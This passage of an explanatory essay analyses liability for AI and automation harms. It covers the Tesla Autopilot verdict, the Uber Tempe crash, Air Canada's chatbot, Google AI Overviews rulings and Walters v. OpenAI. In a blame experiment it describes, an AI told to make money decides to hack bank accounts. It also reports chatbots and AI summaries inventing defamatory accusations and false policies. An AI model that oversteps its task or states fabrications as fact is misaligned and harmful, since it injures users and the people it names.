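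These explanations don't clear Tesla of fault. Electrek points out that the company publishes no mileage data that outsiders can audit, so its crash rate per mile could be falling or rising. Tesla also redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, citing confidential business information, whereas General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Without the narratives, outsiders can't tell whether the software caused a crash or another driver ran a red light.

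Transmitted data can also miss the worst crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal note in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data. They say this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes, so even the maker with the fullest record may undercount deaths.

Mileage data would help, but the crash records would also need sorting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage after trying to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Driverless cars have more automation than the Level 2 cars that Tesla sells, and their operators report under broader rules. The institute discarded 25% of the records it examined, for instance because a person had been driving or no crash had happened. It judged 78% of the rest to be less severe than the crashes people typically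 report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records.

Chatbot companies also differ in how much they investigate and disclose incidents. The database's entry on OpenAI models that reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, draws on OpenAI's own account. A firm that never investigated such an event, or didn't disclose it, would have fewer incidents on record. Public health data has the same problem, because a country that tests more people finds more cases of a disease. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher on the MIT tracker, is working with others on a way to interpret incident data that borrows from disease surveillance.

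### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments avoid the reporting problem by giving all participants the same facts, but their results on cars conflict. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When the human and the machine had both erred, participants blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* infers that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve carmakers.

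*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly reports that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to take over. But a study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* found that participants put more blame on the automation and its manufacturer than on the driver. The details of the story clearly matter, so neither result justifies a general claim that people favour or punish carmakers.

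In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) added the developer to a story about a chatbot. In the basic version, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty-six participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI a mean of 74 and the user 50. Another 54 participants read a version in which the user ordered the hacking, and their mean ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

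A further 78 participants read a version of the basic story in which the developer had skipped its safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. They rated the developer at about 80 as a cause of the loss. The user's ratings for cause and blame fell from about 50 to below 40, even though the user was careless in this version, while the AI's ratings barely changed. Adding a developer to the story may therefore shift blame away from users in particular. In the version with the malicious user, the developer had run the tests, seen the danger and released the AI anyway. The 81 participants who read it judged this developer about as harshly as the one that ran no tests. Both developers had done something wrong, so the experiment can't show how people judge a careful one.

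MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1997) tested the deep-pockets hypothesis, the idea, often assumed by lawyers, that juries punish companies for being rich. Citizens called for jury duty judged a defendant described as a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. In the first of two experiments, they found the corporation liable more often than the wealthy individual and awarded more against it. Wealth by itself apparently made no difference, since verdicts against the poor and wealthy individuals did not differ.

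Other work mostly fits that result. The Jury Expert's *Putting a Face on the Corporate Defendant* (2011) reviews several studies and finds no good evidence for a deep-pockets effect, though jurors treated corporations more harshly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The same jurors were suspicious of injured people who sued, which would partly protect a corporate defendant. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants gave a company and a person nearly identical blame for the same decision. The decision-maker's knowledge of the risk affected blame much more than whether it was a company or a person.

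Three mock trials reported in Plaintiff Magazine (2013), a trade publication for lawyers who represent injured people, come closest to testing the effect of fame. Jurors heard the same evidence about an injury, but the defendant was a homeowner, a local hardware store or a nationally branded chain. The largest award, against the chain, was about five times the smallest. The chain was also bigger and richer than the other two defendants, so the difference can't be attributed to its brand.

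Fame might also matter less than expected if people lump AI systems together. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested this with 684 Americans, who read about a named AI or human that behaved immorally or neutrally. People judged AIs in general by what the one AI had done, so an unknown firm may suffer for a famous firm's mistake.

None of these experiments changes a company's fame while holding its size, wealth and conduct constant, and no published study appears to do so for AI. Nguyen and colleagues invented all the companies in their mock trials, so their results don't measure the effect of brand either.

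Researchers could test this directly by giving every participant the clinic story and asking them to divide the fault among the developer, the software firm, the clinic and the patient. Half would read that the developer was famous and half that it was unfamiliar. Within each half, some would read that the developer was rich and others that it was nearly bankrupt, to separate the effect of fame from that of money. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 250 people in each of two groups would give researchers a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the developer's share.

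People may already have opinions about a real company, such as disliking its chief executive or loving its phones. The researchers could use several famous names and ask participants afterwards how they felt about each. They could also invent a company and show half the participants neutral advertisements for it a week before the study, which would make it familiar without giving it a reputation.

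Press coverage would need a second study. Researchers could collect incidents in which court records or logs later established whose model was involved, then check how often the first news reports had named that developer. If reports named famous developers much more often than obscure ones in otherwise similar cases, that would be brand-visibility bias in the reports themselves.

### The case for naming the largest firms

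There is a good argument that the big firms belong at the top of these lists anyway. They control the products that most people use, so one change to such a product protects many users. In the invented table, Firm A would prevent 20 incidents by halving its rate, while Firm C would prevent only four by eliminating its incidents entirely. A regulator that can contact only one firm should choose Firm A, despite its low rate.

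The argument for naming a well-known company is strongest when it runs its own product. The percentages from Richards and colleagues imply that in nearly nine in ten incidents involving Big Tech, a single organisation was both developer and deployer. In those incidents, no separate integrator or deployer stood between the company and the user, so naming the company was usually a fair description of who had control. Such a company may also hold information that nobody else has. According to the AI Incident Database, before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI reviewed the suspect's ChatGPT conversations and banned the account. It did not alert the police, and says the conversations did not show a credible, imminent threat.

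Control is more divided when someone other than the developer has built the model into a product. In the clinic case, a news report that named only the developer would put no pressure on the software firm to install its medicines filter.

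## A jury divides fault between Tesla and a driver

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver of its car. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is simpler than most disputes over AI because Tesla developed the system and built it into its own product, so there was no separate integrator. Tesla owed far more in damages than its 33% share of the fault would suggest.

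### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's full attention. Off the highway, Autopilot held the car to 45 mph, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of the Tahoe to look at the sky, and it struck them, killing her and seriously injuring him.

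The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. If he had looked up, he could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that took about 11 seconds to cover at his speed.

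The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied the emergency brakes. About a minute earlier, a dashboard message had warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

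McGee had owned the car for three months and had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

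### What Tesla could have changed

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). The claims about design and warnings went to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main arguments about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive.

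Tesla's own manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) responds that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location (geofencing). The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which made a restriction more necessary. Tesla also argues that its system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. But the car already applied a lower speed limit off the highway, so its software could distinguish the two kinds of road at least roughly.

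Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the wheel. McGee's hands were on it for the last 20 seconds, so he passed the check while looking at the floor. A camera pointed at his face might have caught him, but Tesla says only four cars had one for this purpose in 2019. A longer lockout seems the strongest of the plaintiffs' proposals, because it needed no camera. Tesla already had the record of McGee's strikeouts and could have acted on it through software. The plaintiffs' expert Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, testified that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot that day.

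The argument that the car should have braked is weaker. Emergency braking systems in 2019 were designed to brake for the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Tesla says that no car then on sale could have avoided this crash. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and a car that brakes unnecessarily may get hit from behind. Tesla also says that its car detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

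The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing. A Tesla video said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he said that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not affected his purchase. He testified that he knew he was responsible for stopping at signs, but also that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

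For most of these changes, it is hard to tell whether they would have prevented the crash. Cummings conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded as undisputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But in the three months before the crash, Tesla could have changed its software to deal with his habit, and the change would have covered every other driver who behaved like him.

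An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in another fatal crash. Fortune (2023) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer in that trial argued that the system had malfunctioned and turned the wheel too far, while Tesla's lawyers cited human error and the driver's drinking earlier that evening. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could win even if Autopilot had worked as designed, and the victims were bystanders who had never chosen to use it. Either difference may have mattered to the jurors, but two trials are too few to tell which did.

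### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the losses from Benavides Leon's death at $59 million and Angulo's losses at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. Tesla owed only its own 33% share, as under several liability. That share was $19.5 million for the death and $23.1 million for Angulo's losses, or $42.6 million in total. McGee's 67% share was the other $86.4 million, although what he paid depended on his settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the total it owed to about $243 million.

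Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the victim's loss, while punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. The jury could award punitive damages only if it found "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard of proof than for the rest of the case. Hanson Bridgett explains that gross negligence here meant conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety. The judge told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources but not to award an amount that would destroy the company.

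The percentage split does not reduce punitive damages, because they depend on the defendant's own misconduct. Tesla therefore owed nearly twice the victims' losses, although it bore a third of the fault. The table shows how much the result depends on the punitive award. Its last column counts McGee's full share, even though he settled.

| Punitive damages | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive award | Tesla's total | Tesla's part of all damages |
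|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million | 74% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 66% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 50% |
| None | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million | 33% |

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla calculates the cap from its own reduced share, as in the second row. If the cap were based on the victims' full $129 million, it would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla also wants the court to reduce the compensatory damages, since the jury awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested.

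Economists often justify punitive damages on the grounds that wrongdoers sometimes escape liability. If a company pays for only one in five of the harms it wrongfully causes, it should pay five times the loss in that case. Tesla's total damages are 5.7 times its share of the compensatory damages, which would be about right if it paid for one in six comparable crashes. Nobody knows the true proportion. Fortune (2025) reports that courts dismissed many similar cases or Tesla settled them, and the settled cases count as ones Tesla paid for. The jury wasn't asked to make this calculation, so its award would match the true proportion only by chance.

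Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Without punitive damages, refusing would have saved Tesla about $17 million before legal fees.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, as case No. 26-10858. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

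Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that carmakers aren't liable for every harm a reckless driver causes. Florida law also requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, warns that companies will abandon new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. This objection has some force against the braking theory, because no carmaker then offered the braking it called for, but much less against the argument for a longer lockout, which would have restricted an existing feature for drivers who kept misusing it.

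Tesla's best chance may be in challenging the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The foundation argues that such damages are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else. But before trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and increase its profits.

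Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, answers that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla released it before it was safe. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they hired recovered the data and video. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, Michigan Public reports. Tesla argues that the jury should not have heard this evidence, because the judge had rejected the accusation of bad faith before trial. But in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

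The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the cap. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but legislators can introduce it again.

### A test driver in Tempe

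The first known death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car led to a very different result. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary, was looking down. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages.

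The NTSB's 2019 investigation found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. It had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors.

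Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where blame falls on a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot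 disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, mishandled the plane. Public accounts focused on their errors.

The criminal case in Tempe fits this idea fairly well, since only Vasquez was convicted. She did have some control, because she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber decided that she would work alone, that the Volvo's automatic braking would be off and that the software would wait a second before acting. Uber could also have expected her attention to drift, since people are bad at watching for rare events during hours of uneventful driving.

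*Benavides* fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. McGee had more control than Vasquez, because his foot was on the accelerator. The jury gave him most of the blame, as participants did in Awad and colleagues' experiments, but it also blamed Tesla. A driver's large share of fault is evidence of a moral crumple zone only if it exceeds his control over the outcome, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The idea describes Tesla's defence better than it describes the verdict. In a podcast transcript that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that the company had avoided responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat".

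The kind of court explains much of the difference between the two cases. Prosecutors must prove each defendant's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a criminal court can't divide guilt by percentage the way a civil jury can divide fault. Because Uber employed Vasquez, it could face a civil claim for her conduct as well as its own. Tesla didn't employ McGee, so it wasn't liable for his 67% of the fault.

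### What a carmaker and a driver would do differently

Suppose a carmaker could spend $10 million on a stricter lockout that eliminates a 20% chance of a crash causing $129 million in losses. The lockout is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $25.8 million. A carmaker that expects to pay only 33% of the losses wouldn't install it, because doing so would reduce its expected payments by only $8.5 million. A carmaker that expects to pay $242.6 million, as Tesla would under the verdict, would install it because its expected payments would fall by $48.5 million. But it would also spend $40 million on a lockout that prevents only $25.8 million in expected losses, which is the kind of overspending Tesla's supporters fear.

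The verdict also gives carmakers reasons to choose more modest product names, act on records of repeated misuse and settle more cases. They might be tempted to record less about their drivers, because Tesla's log of strikeouts helped the plaintiffs. But Tesla's trouble over the crash data shows the risk of having nothing to hand over. Electrek reported in February 2026 that Tesla was dropping the Autopilot name and product. California's motor vehicle regulator had been pressing Tesla over the name, so the verdict was at most one reason for the change. Tesla's earlier recall followed an NHTSA investigation and came before the trial.

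Drivers have less reason to change. McGee's $86.4 million share is far more than almost any driver could pay, so a larger share would hardly deter drivers more. Someone who reaches for a phone at 62 mph is already risking their own life, and the prospect of a verdict is unlikely to stop them, but losing the car's driver assistance for the rest of the week might.

A paid test driver who knows about Vasquez's conviction has a stronger reason to put the phone away, but fear of prosecution doesn't make it easier to stay attentive during an uneventful shift. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in late 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored them in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Vasquez's prosecution can't have prompted those changes, because she wasn't charged until 2020.

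## False statements: an airline's chatbot, Google's search summaries and lawyers' filings

Tesla told its drivers to watch the road, but a jury still assigned it a third of the fault for a crash. Companies that offer chatbots and AI summaries similarly ask users to check the output because it may be wrong. Judges have treated this request very differently from case to case. Air Canada and Google both lost after arguing that users could have checked. OpenAI won a case in which the user did check, and courts punish lawyers who file AI output without checking it.

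### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

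Moffatt booked two full-price flights, applied for the refund within a week and spent months arguing with the airline by email. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. Moffatt took the case, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result.

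Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". That phrase was Rivers's, although the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) attributes it to the airline in *AI and Liability*. The airline's argument was broader, since it would also have excused the airline from liability for its human employees' mistakes. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

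He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check one against the other. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer in those terms would have protected it.

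The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Rivers's sums contain two addition errors of C$10 each, so Moffatt should have received C$20 more in damages.

Air Canada was the only respondent. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether an outside firm supplied it or whether it used a language model. Suing a supplier would have been harder for Moffatt, because Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with its customer, which a supplier would not have had.

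Leaving the supplier out did little harm in this case. Air Canada wrote the refund policy and ran the website, so it could have compared the chatbot's answer with its own page once and protected every later customer. The small award is a bigger problem. If one misled passenger in 50 claims C$651, each error costs the airline about C$13 on average. An airline that cared only about damages would not pay C$20 to prevent an error. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, though it is a useful warning to any company that puts a chatbot on its website.

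### Google's summaries in a Munich court

Google places AI Overviews, short texts written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, somebody searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, linked it to subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised people not to pay unjustified demands.

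The publisher and a related company swore that they had nothing to do with the businesses behind the alleged traps, and Google offered no substantial evidence against this. The overview's first cited source, a law firm's warning about another business, mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a note that people should not confuse the shop with the dubious business.

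The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ruled for the publishers on May 28, 2026. It issued a preliminary injunction against eight of the ten claims that the shop's owner had challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages.

The main dispute was over whose statement the overview was. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine's operator need only act once somebody reports an obvious violation to it. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that operators can't check every page they list. Google argued that its overviews deserved the same treatment because they only display information from other websites. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the company as saying that overviews are designed to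 "reflect" what is already on the web.

The Munich judges disagreed for several reasons:

- The overview was in its own words and had its own structure, with an opening "Yes" and a section of advice.
- It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other businesses.
- Google alone could influence the algorithms, and it could compare an overview with the pages it drew on without contacting their owners.
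- People can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries.

The judges also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some work to disprove. I think this is the court's best argument, because it doesn't depend on how much an overview resembles a newspaper article.

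Google could invoke freedom of expression, but the judges gave this argument little weight. They reasoned that because an algorithm had produced the text, it was mainly part of Google's business and only secondarily, if at all, an expression of anyone's opinion.

### Why "users can check" failed

Google argued at the hearing that people know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said that the chance to refute a statement by further research "does not generally relieve one of liability for that statement" (English translation published by PPC Land, 2026).

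The judges compared an overview to a magazine cover. German courts accept that some people read only the front page, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges considered an overview to be complete in itself too. They found nothing in the disputed text to suggest it was unreliable, and therefore no reason for users to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

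A prominent warning beside the text might have weakened the point about reliability, but it would not have affected the finding that the words were Google's own.

The ruling may also be narrower than the headlines suggested. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only when somebody complains, but did not decide because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that the role of complaints may matter most in practice. Under the ruling, a company that receives one may have to compare the disputed text with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious.

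Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*). No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December.

### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI summaries. A perfume distributor had asked it to stop a search engine from listing cheap imitations of its brands in AI-generated answers. The court found that a normally informed user recognises such answers as a new format for search results and does not expect the operator to create content of its own (LG Berlin II, 2026). It considered this obvious enough that the operator didn't need to distance itself from the text.

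The rulings differ partly because the distributor relied mainly on trade mark law, which required it to show that the search engine used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed, since other websites did compare the perfumes with their imitations, but no website had made the accusation against the Munich publishers. A court could therefore follow both rulings by holding the operator responsible for what the AI adds but not for what it accurately summarises.

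The two courts contradict each other about control, however. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence the system that wrote the text, while the Berlin judges held that the operator had no decisive influence on the content because it depended on what others had published. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the company's own would encourage companies to suppress too much.

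Schneier supports the Munich position. He argues that a company which hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and that exempting AI would reward companies for replacing staff with it. He estimates that there are 16,000 wrong summaries per second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary. If a third did, the figure would be about 5,000. Schneier accepts that most of the errors are harmless.

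### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the American journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he provided. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was fabricated, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

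Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that she gave three reasons, each enough on its own to defeat Walters's claim.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. Cason, as quoted by the think tank AEI, observed that ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not reach the document and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Riehl did not believe the accusation, so in her view it had no defamatory meaning.

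Her second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not call anyone to rebut him.

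The third reason was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he conceded under oath. He could not obtain punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the defamation claim against OpenAI was too weak to show much about how stronger claims would fare. He points out that if OpenAI's warnings are always enough to avoid liability, defamation suits over chatbots will fail. He also notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice gives it an advantage because, as the largest firm in the industry, it more or less sets the standard it has to meet. A smaller developer may lack the money to meet that standard.

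In another American case, a judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google is liable.

### The same kind of lie in two legal systems

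In both Munich and Georgia, an AI system invented a link between a real name and dishonest conduct. The results differed partly because the judges considered different readers. Cason asked what someone in Riehl's position would have believed, and Riehl was a sceptical journalist who sat on the foundation's board. The Munich judges considered an ordinary person who searches for a shop, reads the first few lines and moves on.

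The claims also required different proof. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law allows an injunction against someone who directly infringes a right, whether or not they were careless. Walters wanted money, so he had to prove fault, and he had no loss to compensate.

If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, they would probably have cleared the first obstacle, since the judges in Munich had found no warning in the text and potential customers had every reason to take it literally. Proving fault would have been harder. Their best evidence would have been the complaint of February 2, because a company looks much more careless if it repeats an accusation after being told why it is false. Walters had no such evidence. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters would have had a real loss, but Riehl would have been a more obvious defendant, because he had the means to check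 the story and had already begun to doubt it.

A disclaimer raises a further difficulty in defamation cases, because the person who reads it isn't the person harmed by the falsehood. Riehl lost nothing if ChatGPT was wrong about Walters. Someone who decides not to buy from Verlagshaus24 loses very little by not checking what the AI said, while the shop loses a customer and never learns why. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that allegedly identified him as a sex offender. He never agreed to any terms about checking the summaries, and he cannot make other people check them.

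### Lawyers who file invented citations

Unlike the grieving traveller, a lawyer is expected to check what a chatbot says. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and is responsible for the text even if another person or an AI wrote the first draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, was not a party to the case.

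Such cases have continued. Atherton's list of entries added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026 includes at least nine about court filings or rulings with invented or inaccurate legal authorities. Four of their titles record sanctions against lawyers, including four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, and none records a penalty for the company that made the tool. In April 2026, the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, so inexperience and lack of money don't explain all of these errors. One entry concerns an Indian tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents in its own decision, which suggests that judges don't always catch them either.

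Courts have good reasons to punish the lawyer. A judge has direct authority over the lawyers in a case, while a software company has signed nothing and made no promise to the court. The lawyer is also trained to check citations and knows which ones the argument depends on.

A fine of $5,000 gives lawyers little reason to check their citations. In a hypothetical brief with 40 citations, a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour might need six minutes to read the relevant passage of each case, which would cost $1,600. If there is a 5% chance that the brief contains an invented case and a 50% chance that somebody notices, the expected fine is $125. Confirming that each case exists might take half a minute, or $133 for all 40, so the fine alone wouldn't quite justify even that quick check. Most lawyers have stronger reasons to do it, such as the risk of losing the case, the client or their licence.

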